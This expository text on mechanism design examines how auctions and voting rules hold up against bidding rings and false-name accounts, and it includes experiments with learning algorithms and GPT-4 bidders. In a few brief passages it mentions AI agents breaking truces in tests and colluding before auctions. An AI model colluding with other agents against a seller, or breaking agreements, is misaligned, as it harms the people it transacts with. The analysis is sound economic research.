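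In *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, Klemperer (2002) considers ascending auctions particularly vulnerable to collusion. Idowu and colleagues report that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids instead, because a ring member can then break the agreement before the others notice. Klemperer suggests a hybrid, the Anglo-Dutch auction, in which the price rises until two bidders remain and each then submits a sealed bid. This format might not stop the ring in the example. To reach the final stage, the partner would have to keep bidding past $40, which would give the leader time to raise her sealed bid to about $90.

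Laboratory evidence on the choice of format is mixed. Hinloopen and colleagues had 144 students bid in groups of three. The students knew one another's values and saw a non-binding agreement that only the bidder with the highest value would enter. More groups kept to the agreement in the ascending auction than in the first-price auction, and the first-price auction earned the seller more. But the ascending auction was better at giving the item to the bidder who valued it most.

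Earlier experiments had found little difference between formats. Hinloopen and colleagues note that in some of them the researchers enforced the ring's agreement, which removed the temptation to cheat that is supposed to make first-price auctions safer. That doesn't explain the results of *Collusion through communication in auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2018), where subjects could break any promise. Talking alone lowered prices only a little, but when bidders could also pay one another, over 70% of auctions ended near the minimum price in both sealed formats. Evidently many people kept bargains they could have profited from breaking, so a seller shouldn't count on a first-price auction to break up a ring whose members trust each other. AI agents may be less likely to keep such bargains, since models broke truces in the vending-machine tests.

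### How a ring picks its winner

In Robinson's model, bidders know one another's values, but real ring members have to find out who values the item most. Each has a reason to lie if the answer determines what she pays or receives. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe how a ring can solve this problem by running a second-price auction among its members.

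A mediator from outside the auction, the ring centre, first pays every member of the ring a fixed sum. The members then report their values to the centre. It tells the member with the highest report to bid that amount in the auction and tells the others not to bid. If she wins, she pays the seller the auction price and pays the centre the difference between the second-highest report in the ring and that price.

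Suppose the centre expects to collect an average of $20 per auction, so it gives both members of the two-person ring $10 in advance. The leader wins, pays the seller $40 and pays the centre another $50. Her total of $90 is what she would have paid without a ring, and it doesn't depend on her own report, so she has no reason to lie. Including the advance payments, she gains $20 and her partner gains $10. Without the ring, she would have gained $10 and her partner nothing. The centre makes $30 this time and loses money at other auctions.

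The ring gains the second-highest value among its members minus the highest value outside it, or zero if that difference is negative. If the leader had teamed up with the $40 bidder instead, the $90 bidder would still have set the price and the ring would have gained nothing. Rings therefore invite every serious competitor. Auctioneers and ring members told Graham and Marshall that two rings at the same auction invariably merge. One retired auctioneer claimed that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

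The procedure needs someone who can advance money and whom every member trusts, although software could do the calculations. It is also vulnerable to two members forming a smaller ring, in which they agree to report only the higher of their two values. Graham and Marshall's model excludes such side deals, but they report that smaller rings do form within rings in practice.

### Raising the reserve price

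A reserve price is the lowest price the seller will accept. With a reserve of $80 in the second-price auction, the ring pays $80 instead of $40, and its gain falls from $50 to $10. If the three bidders compete, the price is $90 with or without the reserve. But if no bidder values the item at more than $75, a reserve of $80 leaves it unsold.

Graham and Marshall prove that the best reserve price rises with the size of the ring. The effect is easy to calculate for three bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, when the item is worth nothing to the seller. If they compete, her best reserve is $50 and she earns about $53 on average. If all three collude, she faces what amounts to a single buyer, whose value is the highest of the three. At a reserve of S dollars, her expected revenue is

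S × [1 − (S/100)³].

With the ring, a reserve of $50 brings the seller only about $44 on average. The best reserve is about $63, which brings in $47 on average but leaves the item unsold in a quarter of auctions, compared with an eighth at $50. Raising the reserve recovers roughly a third of what the ring cost her.

The higher reserve also hurts the bidders. In this example, each earns about $5.30 on average in the ring, compared with $5.70 if all three compete and the seller sets the lower reserve. Yet no single bidder would gain by leaving the ring, because the seller has already set her reserve in expectation of collusion. Graham and Marshall find this dilemma for evenly spread values when there are fewer than five bidders.

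In an open auction, the seller can also watch for signs of a ring. If bidding stops suspiciously early, some auctioneers invent a higher bid to push the price up. Rings respond by staging competition among their own members. In Graham and Marshall's model, these sham bids hide the ring so well that the seller earns the same on average as in a sealed second-price auction.

### Can a seller make collusion pointless?

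Reserve prices limit the damage from collusion, while the theory of collusion-proof design looks for rules under which a ring gains nothing by colluding. It starts from the premise that ring members hide information from one another. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models a ring whose organiser, like a seller, has to give members a reason to reveal what they know. *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions* (Gorelkina, 2018) calls an auction robust if no cartel can agree on a side contract.

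One solution is to fix the total that the bidders pay. With three bidders and values spread evenly between $0 and $100, a second-price auction without a reserve brings in $50 on average. The seller can instead collect exactly $50 from the group every time, give the item to the bidder with the highest report, and divide the bill so that each bidder's expected payment is the same as in the second-price auction. If t(v) is what a bidder with value v would pay there on average, counting the times she loses, then

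payment = t(v) − average of t for the other two + $50/3, with t(v) = (2/3) × v³/100².

If three bidders value the item at $100, $90 and $40, the first pays about $57, the second pays about $30, and the third receives about $37, for a net total of $50. Each bidder maximises her expected profit by reporting her value truthfully if the others do. If all three collude, they can't change the total, and the only effect of a false report may be to send the item to someone who values it less.

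*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) showed that, in a large class of cases, a seller facing a ring can earn as much as she could without one, even if the bidders' values are correlated. But *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000), which studied a public good, found that collusion did make the outcome worse when the participants' values were positively correlated.

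The result depends on strong assumptions. Bidders must care only about average profit and be able to afford losses like that of the bidder at $90 in the example, who pays $30 and receives nothing. The seller must know how values are distributed. Bidders must also decide separately whether to take part, before they can collude. Three bidders who learn in advance that their values are all below $50 would stay away together, and AI agents that can talk before they register could do that easily.

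A ring that includes only some bidders creates another problem, because it can take money from the bidders outside it. If the $90 bidder reports zero, she and the leader together pay about $24 less, and the outsider receives $24 less. The seller still gets her $50, but the outsider would have been better off not taking part. Che and Kim's result extends to partial rings only if the rules also protect the bidders outside the ring.

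### Programs that learn by trial and error

All these arguments assume bidders who understand the auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Market Design for AI Algorithms* (2022), instead used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the early pricing experiments. Two programs valued an item at 1 and bid for it again and again, in steps of 0.05 between 0.05 and 0.95. For each possible bid, a program stored an estimate of long-run profit. It normally placed the bid with the highest estimate and tried a random one in about one round out of a thousand. After each round, it updated only the estimate for the bid it had just placed:

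new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest estimate).

In a single auction, theory predicts bids of 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.90 or 0.95 under the first-price rule, so the seller should do well under both. The programs learned to bid 0.95 in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction they kept cycling between much lower bids, even in a simulation of 100 million rounds.

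A cycle runs roughly as follows. Both programs bid, say, 0.30 and each wins half the time. One happens to try 0.35 and wins every round. The other stops winning, lowers its estimate of the profit from bidding 0.30 and starts trying other bids, which soon makes 0.35 less profitable for its rival too. Both then try a wide range of bids until, by chance, they both return to low ones.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference between the formats to the incentives of the program with the higher bid. In both formats, the losing program has a reason to bid more. In a first-price auction, the winning program also has a reason to bid less, because it pays its own bid, and this brings both programs' bids back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect its payment, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

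The programs reached these low bids without a plan. They exchanged no messages, and their estimates did not depend on the rival's past bids, so neither could adopt a strategy of punishing the other. They also did not discover how to take turns winning at a low price, which is in theory the most promising scheme for patient bidders in second-price auctions.

### What losing bidders find out

Banchio and Skrzypacz then told each program its rival's bid after every round, so the program could calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. The low bids disappeared from the first-price auction. Without this information, a program rarely retries a bid that once did badly, so its estimate for that bid can stay wrong for a long time.

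A bidder can make this calculation without seeing every bid. Banchio and Mantegazza, cited by Banchio and Skrzypacz, found that it is enough to show each bidder the outcomes she could have obtained with other bids. In a first-price auction, that means telling her what she needed to bid to win. When Google moved its display advertising from second-price to first-price auctions, it similarly began to show bidders the highest competing bid.

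Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found the same effect among programs that set prices. Two sellers each had a cost of 2 and faced a buyer willing to pay up to 10. When the programs learned only from the prices they had charged, their prices settled well above cost. When they also calculated what every other price would have earned, their prices quickly fell to just above cost. Telling the programs only that demand falls as prices rise was much more effective at lowering prices than making them experiment more.

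However, these programs counted only current profit. When Asker and colleagues had them count future profit too and respond to the previous round's prices, even the programs that did the full calculation set prices above the competitive level, though well below those of programs that learned only from their own actions. Some of the excess came from the threat that a price cut would be punished with lower profits, but much of it did not.

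Feedback can also help bidders monitor each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz report that Decarolis and colleagues simulated advertising auctions with programs that remembered past rounds. More detailed information raised the advertisers' rewards and lowered the auctioneer's revenue. These auctions used other payment rules and bidders with different values, so the results don't directly contradict the first-price result. But they suggest that publishing bids may help programs with memory hold prices down.

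### Language models as bidders

Fish and colleagues repeated the first-price experiment in March 2024 with two GPT-4 agents that valued the item equally. Each of the 24 runs lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each agent learned the lowest bid that would have won, the kind of feedback that had restored competition among Q-learning programs.

The outcome depended on one phrase in the prompt. Agents told that lower bids lead to lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value per round on average, while agents told that higher bids are more likely to win earned 0.6%. The seller's revenue was therefore about 77% of the item's value with the first phrase and almost 99% with the second. Both statements are true of any first-price auction, and neither mentions the competitor. Feedback evidently doesn't guarantee competition among language models. But Fish and colleagues ran no second-price auctions,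 so their results don't show which format is safer for a seller.

Low bids can also be mistakes. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five models bid to maximise expected profit and compared their bids with results from published experiments on people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in sealed auctions where each bidder knew her own value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash strayed further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, as people do. In second-price auctions, most models that erred bid less than the item was worth to them. A seller could lose revenue because of such errors and wrongly suspect collusion.

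Sealed bidding makes it harder for a ring to catch cheats, but the same experiments show that it also makes honest bidders more prone to mistakes. In Shah and colleagues' reconstruction, people's bids in a sealed second-price auction miss the theoretical bid by 9.3% of its average level, compared with 3.5% when they can watch the price rise and see others drop out. GPT-4o also bid closer to theory in ascending auctions.

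### Choosing a format for AI bidders

Designers of markets for AI agents have mostly relied on formats that suit bidding rings. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes some markets that allocate computing time through reverse second-price auctions and others that assign work to agents through the VCG mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several goods and charges each winner for the loss she causes the other bidders. The paper argues for first-price auctions instead, partly because of Robinson's result and partly because a bidder in a second-price auction has to trust the auctioneer to report the other bids honestly. Bidders in a first-price auction don't report their true values, but the paper argues that this matters less when they face strong competition and their values are only weakly related.

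The better format depends on how the agents reach their bids. Members of Robinson's ring agree on a plan, and a first-price auction gives them a reason to abandon it. Q-learning programs have no plan, but a first-price auction still leads them to bid low. If agents can exchange messages or money, a seller should worry more about rings and choose sealed first-price bids, although the experiments by Agranov and Yariv suggest that this may not be enough. If she knows that the bidders are simple learners that cannot communicate, a second-price auction is safer. Language models can make plans and can also fall into habits, so neither the research on rings nor the research on Q-learning settles which format is better for them.

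A seller who doesn't know what kind of agents will bid could combine sealed first-price bids with private feedback that tells each bidder only what she needed to bid to win. Simple learning algorithms need little more than that to compete. This feedback is less useful to a bidding ring than a public list of names and bids, although a designated winner who loses will still suspect her partner. The seller should first test this design with the models she expects and with several prompts, since a single phrase in the prompt changed GPT-4's bids considerably.

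The seller can also set a reserve price, which limits her losses whether the low bids result from agreement or accident. With a reserve of 0.60, Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs could not have won at 0.30. But to choose a good reserve, she needs a good idea of what the item is worth to the bidders, and she can't learn that from past bids if the agents have kept them low.

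## Can an auction withstand one bidder with many accounts?

A second-price auction of a single good can withstand extra accounts, but an auction of several goods can do so only if the seller accepts that the goods won't always go to the bidders who value them most. Theorists have proved that even for a single good, a seller who wants truthful bids has almost no alternative to the second-price format.

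### Two goods and two accounts

A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets participants bid on any combination. The standard strategy-proof mechanism is VCG, which picks the allocation with the highest total bids. Each winner pays the loss she causes the other bidders, which is the highest total they could reach without her minus the total they reach with her.

Suppose a rival offers $100 for goods A and B together and nothing for either alone. Another bidder values each good at $40 and the pair at $80. If she bids truthfully, the rival wins and pays $80. Instead, she uses two accounts, bidding $100 for A with one and $100 for B with the other, and wins both goods with a total of $200. Each account pays only for the loss it causes the other participants, measured by their bids. Without the first account, the others would get at most $100 in value, whether the rival took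 the pair or the second account took B. With the first account present, the second still gets B, which counts as $100. The first account therefore pays $100 − $100 = $0, and by the same calculation so does the second. The seller's revenue falls from $80 to zero. The same two bids would have won even if the pair had been worth only $1 to the bidder.

In Conitzer and Yokoo's version of this example, the accounts bid only $80 each, and each pays $100 − $80 = $20. Higher bids lower the payments but are riskier. If a third bidder had offered $90 for A alone, the account that bid $100 for A would have paid $90, more than both goods are worth to its owner. The trick therefore requires some idea of what the others will bid. But a false-name-proof mechanism must prevent any gain from using extra accounts, whatever the others bid, so one profitable case shows that VCG fails.

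Two separate bidders who would otherwise lose can do the same by agreement. If one values A at $40 and the other values B at $40, they can both bid $100 and win the goods for nothing. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, but each depends on the other to keep it. If the second bids only $40, she still pays nothing, while the first pays $60 for a good worth $40 to her. Someone who owns both accounts doesn't face this risk. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) treats false names as a restricted kind of collusion, in which the accomplices don't want the goods themselves and act for a side payment.

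Extra accounts can also make goods cheaper for a bidder who would have won them anyway. In Yokoo's example, she values A at $6 and B at $5, and a rival offers $8 for the pair. With one account, she wins both and pays $8. If she bids $6 for A from one account and $5 for B from another, the first pays $8 − $5 = $3 and the second pays $8 − $6 = $2. She pays $5 in total, saving $3 without misstating her value for either good.

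A bidder may abandon an account after it has won. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an auction in which one bidder offers $100 for A and B together and another offers $40 for A. A third bidder wants only B, which she values at $20, so she would lose if she bid honestly. Instead, she bids $100 for A from one account and $60 for B from another. The first account wins A for $40 and the second wins B for nothing. She then stops answering messages to the first account, never pays the $40, and keeps B.

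### Why no repair is complete

A better payment formula cannot repair VCG. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is Pareto efficient, meaning that none always achieves the highest total value. The proof compares three markets. In each, a rival values the pair of goods at $100 and either good alone at nothing.

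In the first market, one bidder values A at $80 and another values B at $80. An efficient mechanism gives each of them her good, because $160 is more than $100. The bidder for A would still win if she valued it at $21, and she would not take part if the auction then charged her more than $21. She must also pay at most $21 when she reports $80, or she would report $21 instead. The same argument limits the other bidder's payment to $21.

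In the second market, a single bidder values each good at $80 and the pair at $160. She could pose as the two bidders of the first market and get both goods for at most $42. If the mechanism is false-name-proof, it can't charge her more than $42 when she uses one account.

In the third market, a bidder values each good at $40 and the pair at $80. Efficiency requires that the rival win. But this bidder can claim to value each good at $80, just like the bidder in the second market, and get the pair for at most $42. She gains at least $38 by lying and needs only one account to do it, so the mechanism isn't even strategy-proof. The possibility of false names has forced the price of the pair so low that an ordinary misreport is profitable.

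VCG is safe if the goods don't complement one another. Yokoo and colleagues show that it is false-name-proof if a newcomer always adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. The two accounts in the opening example violate this condition. The account that offers $100 for A adds nothing to the total when the rival is the only other bidder, but it adds $100 when the account for B is also present.

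The condition holds, for instance, when the seller offers identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Both the bidders' true values and their bids must satisfy it, because one bidder who wrongly claims that the goods are worth more together can make false names profitable for another. Conitzer and Yokoo add that the condition is of limited use, since complementary goods are often the reason for holding a combinatorial auction.

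### What the safe mechanisms give up

The simplest false-name-proof mechanism, the Set mechanism, sells all the goods as one bundle in a second-price auction. Extra accounts can't help a bidder, as in any second-price auction of a single item. But if ten bidders each want a different good and value it at $100, one of them wins all ten and the auction produces $100 of value out of a possible $1,000. With m goods, the Set mechanism guarantees only 1/m of the highest possible total value.

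The Minimal Bundle mechanism avoids some of this waste. It starts with the highest bidder but gives her only the goods she needs, then moves on to the next bidder whose goods are still available. Each winner pays the highest bid from anyone else whose bundle overlaps with hers. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate it with four goods and five bids:

| Bidder | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 for A and B | wins, pays $70 |
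| 2 | $80 for C and D | wins, pays $70 |
| 3 | $70 for B and D | loses |
| 4 | $60 for C | loses |
| 5 | $50 for A | loses |

Bidder 3's bid sets both prices because it overlaps with both winning bundles. If bidder 1 bought A and B through separate accounts, she would pay $50 for A and $70 for B, or $120 instead of $70. The Set mechanism would have given her all four goods and achieved a total value of $100 rather than $180. But the Minimal Bundle mechanism also loses value when many small bids add up to more than a large one. In the first market of the proof, it would give the pair to the rival and achieve $100 instead of $160.

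This mechanism is protected because a bundle never costs more than its parts. Under VCG, Yokoo's bidder paid $8 for a pair whose parts cost $3 and $2, so she saved $3 by splitting her bid. Yokoo reports that a designer can find payments that make an allocation rule false-name-proof exactly when the rule satisfies a condition of this kind, called subadditivity.

Better mechanisms are possible, but not much better in the worst case. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* cites a proof that, under a minor technical condition, no false-name-proof mechanism for m goods can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest total value. The limit is two thirds for two goods and 18% for ten. One known mechanism reaches this limit, but it is false-name-proof only if each bidder wants a single bundle. If bidders can also abandon accounts after winning, the limit falls to 1/m, which selling everything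 as one bundle already guarantees.

A typical auction may do much better than the worst case. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a false-name-proof mechanism that can sell the goods as one bundle or in smaller ones. In simulations, it achieved a higher total value than always selling one bundle.

### How much does VCG lose?

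A seller may prefer to keep VCG and put up with some false names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that truthful bidding is only a means to an end. If the goods complement one another only weakly, false names may do less harm than a mechanism designed to prevent them.

They measure complementarity by a number α, the largest factor by which a good's additional value can grow as a bidder acquires other goods. In their example, a company values either of two broadband licences at $1 billion and both at $8 billion. The first licence adds $1 billion and the second adds $7 billion, so α is 7. A competitor values either licence, or both together, at $4 billion. It enters under two names, bids $8 billion for a different licence under each, and wins both for a total of $2 billion. The licences' value to the winner falls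 from $8 billion to $4 billion.

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prove that VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the highest total value in equilibrium, even if every bidder uses false names. This bound is nearly the best possible, since VCG can fall to 1/α in some auctions. When α is 2, VCG achieves at least a third of the highest total value, however many goods are on sale, but the known false-name-proof mechanisms can achieve only a twentieth with 20 goods, even if the goods don't complement one another at all.

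This is a good argument for VCG in auctions where complementarity is modest, as Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta say it often is in sales of radio spectrum. The guarantee disappears when a bidder has no use for one good without the other, like the rival who offered $100 for the pair, because α is then infinite. The proof also assumes that nobody risks a loss by bidding more than the goods are worth to her. The owner of the two $100 accounts took that risk. A second version of the theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it holds only if no more than one bidder uses false names.

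Both versions assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, but some of the learning programs in the pricing and auction experiments never did. A false-name-proof mechanism requires only that each bidder recognise that honesty is her best strategy. The theorems also concern total value rather than revenue. A government that wants the licences to go to the firms that can use them best may accept manipulated bids, but a private seller who receives $2 billion instead of $4 billion probably won't.

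### One good and five requirements

With a single good, the second-price auction is both efficient and safe from false names. But an organiser may not want the good to go to the highest bidder. Besides the concert promoters mentioned earlier, this applies to blockchain designers, who often prefer to assign the right to add the next block partly at random, so that no participant becomes too powerful. Pan and colleagues asked whether a Sybil-proof mechanism can do this. They impose five requirements:

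- A bidder who values the good at zero pays nothing.
- The mechanism is non-wasteful, meaning that it always hands out the whole good.
- The mechanism is symmetric, so the result depends on the bids and not on whose names are on them.
- The mechanism is strategy-proof, which Pan and colleagues call incentive compatibility.
- The mechanism is Sybil-proof, so a truthful bidder never gains by adding another account.

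Without the last requirement, the designer can use any rule under which a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, from an equal lottery to an auction, and add payments that make honest bidding optimal. The requirement rules out all of these except the second-price auction with ties broken at random.

In a free ticket lottery, a person can gain by adding accounts. If two fans each value a ticket at $60 and have one account each, they have an even chance of winning, which is worth $30 to each of them. If one of them adds an account, her chance rises to two thirds, worth $40. Favouring higher bids doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose that the chance of winning is proportional to the bid and the payments make truthful bidding optimal. With one account each, each fan expects a gain of about $18.40. If one of them adds a second account that also bids $60, she expects a total gain of about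 $22.70.

To see the general argument, suppose that a bidder can open any number of accounts. She values the ticket at $100 and faces one rival who values it at $60. If she bids $60 from each of 99 accounts, then by symmetry each of the 100 accounts, including her rival's, has a 1% chance of winning, so she wins 99% of the time. She pays at most $60 per win on average, because an honest bidder who values the ticket at $60 would never accept worse terms. Her expected gain is therefore at least 99% of $40, or $39.60, and more accounts bring it closer to $40. To keep her from doing this, the mechanism must give her a gain of at least $40 when she bids honestly from one account.

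Pan and colleagues get the same result even though their condition considers only one extra account at a time. Suppose that some mechanism always leaves the lower bidders at least a 10% chance between them, however many there are. Our bidder at $100 faces n − 1 rivals at $60 and adds an account that also bids $60. There are now n accounts at that level, and they share the 10% equally. The new account therefore brings her at least

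($100 − $60) × 0.1/n = $4/n.

Her original account earns what it would earn against n real rivals at $60. To make the extra account pointless, the mechanism must let her earn at least $4/n more against n − 1 rivals than against n. Starting with one rival and adding up these differences, she must earn at least

$4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic series without its first term, and it grows without limit. But she can't gain more than $100 from a ticket worth $100 to her, so no such mechanism exists. With enough lower bidders, her chance of winning must get arbitrarily close to 100%.

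The series grows so slowly that, in this example, the required gain exceeds $100 only with about 110 billion accounts. This step of the proof therefore depends on requiring the mechanism to work for any number of accounts.

The rest of the proof applies this result to two bidders. When a huge number of rivals each value the item at $60, a bid slightly above $60 wins almost surely, so a bidder who values it at $100 pays barely more than $60 and gains about $40. She must gain at least as much against a single such rival, since adding more rivals at $60 can only lower her gain. More generally, against a rival with a lower value v, she must gain at least $100 − v.

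It remains to show that she can't gain more. In a mechanism that makes truthful bidding optimal, a bidder's expected gain is the area under the curve of her chance of winning at each bid from zero up to her value. Suppose the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. The mechanism is symmetric and always hands out the ticket, so any two bids' chances of winning against each other add up to one. Her chance of winning therefore averages one half over all pairs of bids, and her gain averages $50. Her gain is never less than $100 − v, which also averages $50, so it must equal $100 − v, and the lower bidder never wins. Pan and colleagues then extend the result to more bidders one at a time.

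Pan and colleagues show that a designer can't get around the theorem by letting participants use as many accounts as they like, if every participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A mechanism in which participants simply report their values would then produce the same result and have to meet the same requirements.

### Ways around the theorem

Selling several tickets at once gives the designer more options, provided that nobody wants more than one. Pan and colleagues describe a mechanism that sometimes draws lots among the highest bidders, with one more bidder in the draw than there are tickets. If two tickets are on sale and the bids are $100, $90, $60 and $20, the mechanism picks two of the top three bidders at random, because the third bid is at least half the first. The $100 bidder has a two-thirds chance of winning and pays $45 if she does, or $30 on average. Adding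 a second account to the draw would guarantee her a ticket, but her two accounts would pay at least $80 on average, and a second ticket would be worthless to her.

That assumption suits fans who want to see the concert. It doesn't suit resellers, who want as many tickets as they can get.

Another option is a weaker condition, which theorists call Bayesian: extra accounts must not increase a bidder's profit on average, given what the bidder believes about the others. Pan and colleagues propose a mechanism that sets a lottery price, which rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach the price, the mechanism draws lots among them and the winner pays that price. Otherwise, it runs a second-price auction. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the price is $66.67 with three bids and $75 with four, and in both cases a lottery happens about a quarter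 of the time.

A bidder who values the item at $90 and faces two rivals expects to gain about $26.30 from this mechanism, compared with $24.30 from a second-price auction. If she adds an account that bids zero, the ticket price rises to $75 and her expected gain falls to about $25.60.

However, she can profit from the empty account if she knows her rivals' values. Suppose they are $70 and $40. With one account, she shares a lottery with the $70 bidder at a ticket price of $66.67 and expects to gain $11.67. With the empty account, the ticket price rises to $75, which excludes the $70 bidder. She then wins the second-price auction for $70 and gains $20. The Bayesian guarantee can therefore fail if AI agents exchange information or learn one another's habits over many auctions. It also assumes that the other bidders are honest and use one account each.

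The seller can also keep the good in some cases. A second-price auction with a reserve price meets all the requirements except non-wastefulness, as long as the reserve doesn't fall when more bidders appear, since a bidder could then lower it with empty accounts. Pan and colleagues also construct a lottery that discourages extra accounts by halving the chance of allocating the good each time an account is added. With ten bidders, the lottery allocates the good less than once in a thousand times, so they don't consider it practical. They leave open whether any Sybil-proof lottery can avoid such extreme waste.

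An auction that doesn't have to encourage truthful bidding can work something like a raffle, in which everyone pays for their entries and their chance of winning is proportional to what they spend. Splitting ten entries between two accounts therefore doesn't change the chance of winning. But participants have to guess how much the others will spend, and rich participants can still buy most of the entries. It is also an open question how close such mechanisms can come to a fair distribution.

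### Exchanges without money

Sybil identities also cause trouble where participants swap goods instead of buying them. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies BRACE, a mechanism for trading bundles of goods without real money. BRACE sets prices in an artificial currency, slightly loosens each participant's budget at random and gives her the lottery over bundles that she likes best within that budget. In a large market, one account hardly affects the prices, so its owner gains almost nothing by misreporting.

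This protection applies to accounts, not to the principals behind them. Nag shows that, under certain conditions, false accounts change prices at most in proportion to their share of all accounts. If every principal's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows, so does the gain from manipulation. But a principal who keeps, say, a tenth of all accounts can still profit in a market of any size if some combination of false reports from those accounts moves prices in her favour. Similarly, an allocation can be fair between accounts but unfair between their owners.

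These results are weaker than Sybil-proofness because they rule out only large gains. If accounts cost something, small gains may not be worth pursuing. In Nag's formula, the cost per account needed to deter manipulation falls roughly with the square root of the number of accounts, so a market with a hundred times as many accounts needs about a tenth of the cost per account.

But Nag assumes that prices are unique and respond smoothly to changes in demand, and notes that BRACE doesn't guarantee this. The formula also contains constants that an organiser would have to estimate for her own market. Nag's most dramatic result, that the mechanism breaks down when one principal owns nearly all accounts, is less surprising given the assumption that each of an ever-growing number of false accounts receives at least a fixed amount of a good in limited supply.

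### Protection from Sybils can help a ring

For a single good, the five requirements lead the seller to the second-price auction. A bidding ring is easiest to sustain in this format because a member who breaks the agreement gains nothing. Sybil-proofness does not raise the price the ring pays.

Rules that prevent bidding rings can encourage Sybils. One collusion-proof design described earlier collects a fixed total from three bidders and pays money to those with low values. If their values are $100, $90 and $40, the lowest bidder receives about $37. If she adds a second account that bids zero, and the seller recalculates the payments for four bidders, her two accounts together receive about $51. The extra account earns her about $14, even though she has no chance of winning the item.

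When only one good is on sale, a sealed first-price auction avoids the worst of both bidding rings and multiple accounts. A winning bidder pays her own bid whatever her other accounts do, so extra accounts gain her nothing. A ring member can gain a lot by breaking the agreement, and she can do so under a new name. But the seller gives up truthful bidding. Resistance to rings therefore conflicts with Sybil-proofness only when bids must also be truthful.

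A seller who prefers the second-price auction can still set a reserve price, which limits how much a ring can save without making false names profitable. But she can't easily tailor the reserve to the size of the ring if she doesn't know how many different people are behind the accounts.

False names are also a problem for bidding rings. The ring described earlier pays every member a fixed sum in advance, so a bidder who joins under ten names could collect ten payments. A public register of verified bidders would protect the seller from false names, but it would also help the ring keep track of its members.

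## Can a voting rule withstand one voter with many votes?

If extra accounts are free, a voting rule can withstand them only by ignoring how many votes each option receives. A single opponent can then turn a near-unanimous decision into a coin toss. Organisers can do better if extra accounts cost something, if voters' preferences follow a simple pattern, or if the rules favour one option from the start.

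### Why majority rule fails

Under majority rule, an extra vote for one's favourite never hurts. It helps most when A and B are tied, because one more vote for A then raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. A voter who values A's victory at $100 should then be willing to pay up to $50 for a second account. B's supporters have the same incentive, so both sides compete to open more accounts.

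The failure matters because majority rule has no obvious substitute. *Safe Voting* (2020) cites May's 1952 theorem as showing that majority rule is the only natural rule for choosing between two options.

### What remains when accounts are free

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) describes all the voting rules, including randomized ones, that are both neutral and anonymity-proof. A neutral rule treats the options alike, so if all voters swapped A and B on their ballots, A and B would swap their chances of winning. A rule is anonymity-proof if no voter does better by staying at home (voluntary participation) or by using free extra accounts to cast more ballots of any kind (strong false-name-proofness).

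Every neutral, anonymity-proof rule works as follows. With a probability k that the designer fixes in advance, the rule ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If the voters disagree, a fair coin decides. With m options, the chance that option X wins is therefore

1/m + (1 − k) × (w − l)/(m(m − 1)),

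where w is the number of options that every voter ranks below X and l is the number that every voter ranks above it.

The ballots have the most influence when k is zero, but even then they have little. If all voters rank A first, B second and C third, A wins two thirds of the time and B wins the rest. With ten options, the one that every voter ranks first wins only one time in five, because the draw usually leaves it out.

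With two options and k at zero, a unanimous electorate gets what it wants and any disagreement leads to a coin toss. If 99 people vote for A and one votes for B, A wins half the time. To see why, write P(a, b) for A's chance of winning with a votes for A and b votes for B, and suppose that A already has a supporter. Another ballot for A may come from a new voter or from that supporter's second account. It must not lower A's chance, or a new voter would stay at home. It must not raise A's chance either, or the existing supporter would cast it herself. The ballot therefore changes nothing, and neither does the next one. The same is true of ballots for B, so

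P(99, 1) = P(1, 1) = 1/2,

where the last step follows from neutrality. The argument doesn't apply to an option's first ballot, which can't be a supporter's second. This is why A may win for certain if nobody votes for B.

Conitzer then adds the requirement that rules be group-strategy-proof. With two options, nothing changes, since A's supporters could improve on the coin toss only if all of B's supporters switched sides against their own interests. With three or more options, only the pure lottery meets the added requirement. Suppose one voter ranks A first, B second and C third, and another ranks them in the opposite order. They disagree about every pair, so each option wins a third of the time. If each voter values her first choice at $100, B at $80 and her last choice at nothing, both expect $60. If both put B first, B wins two thirds of the time, A and C win a sixth each, and both voters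 expect $70. The designer can remove this gain only by setting k to 1, which makes the outcome independent of the ballots.

### Rules that leave nothing to chance

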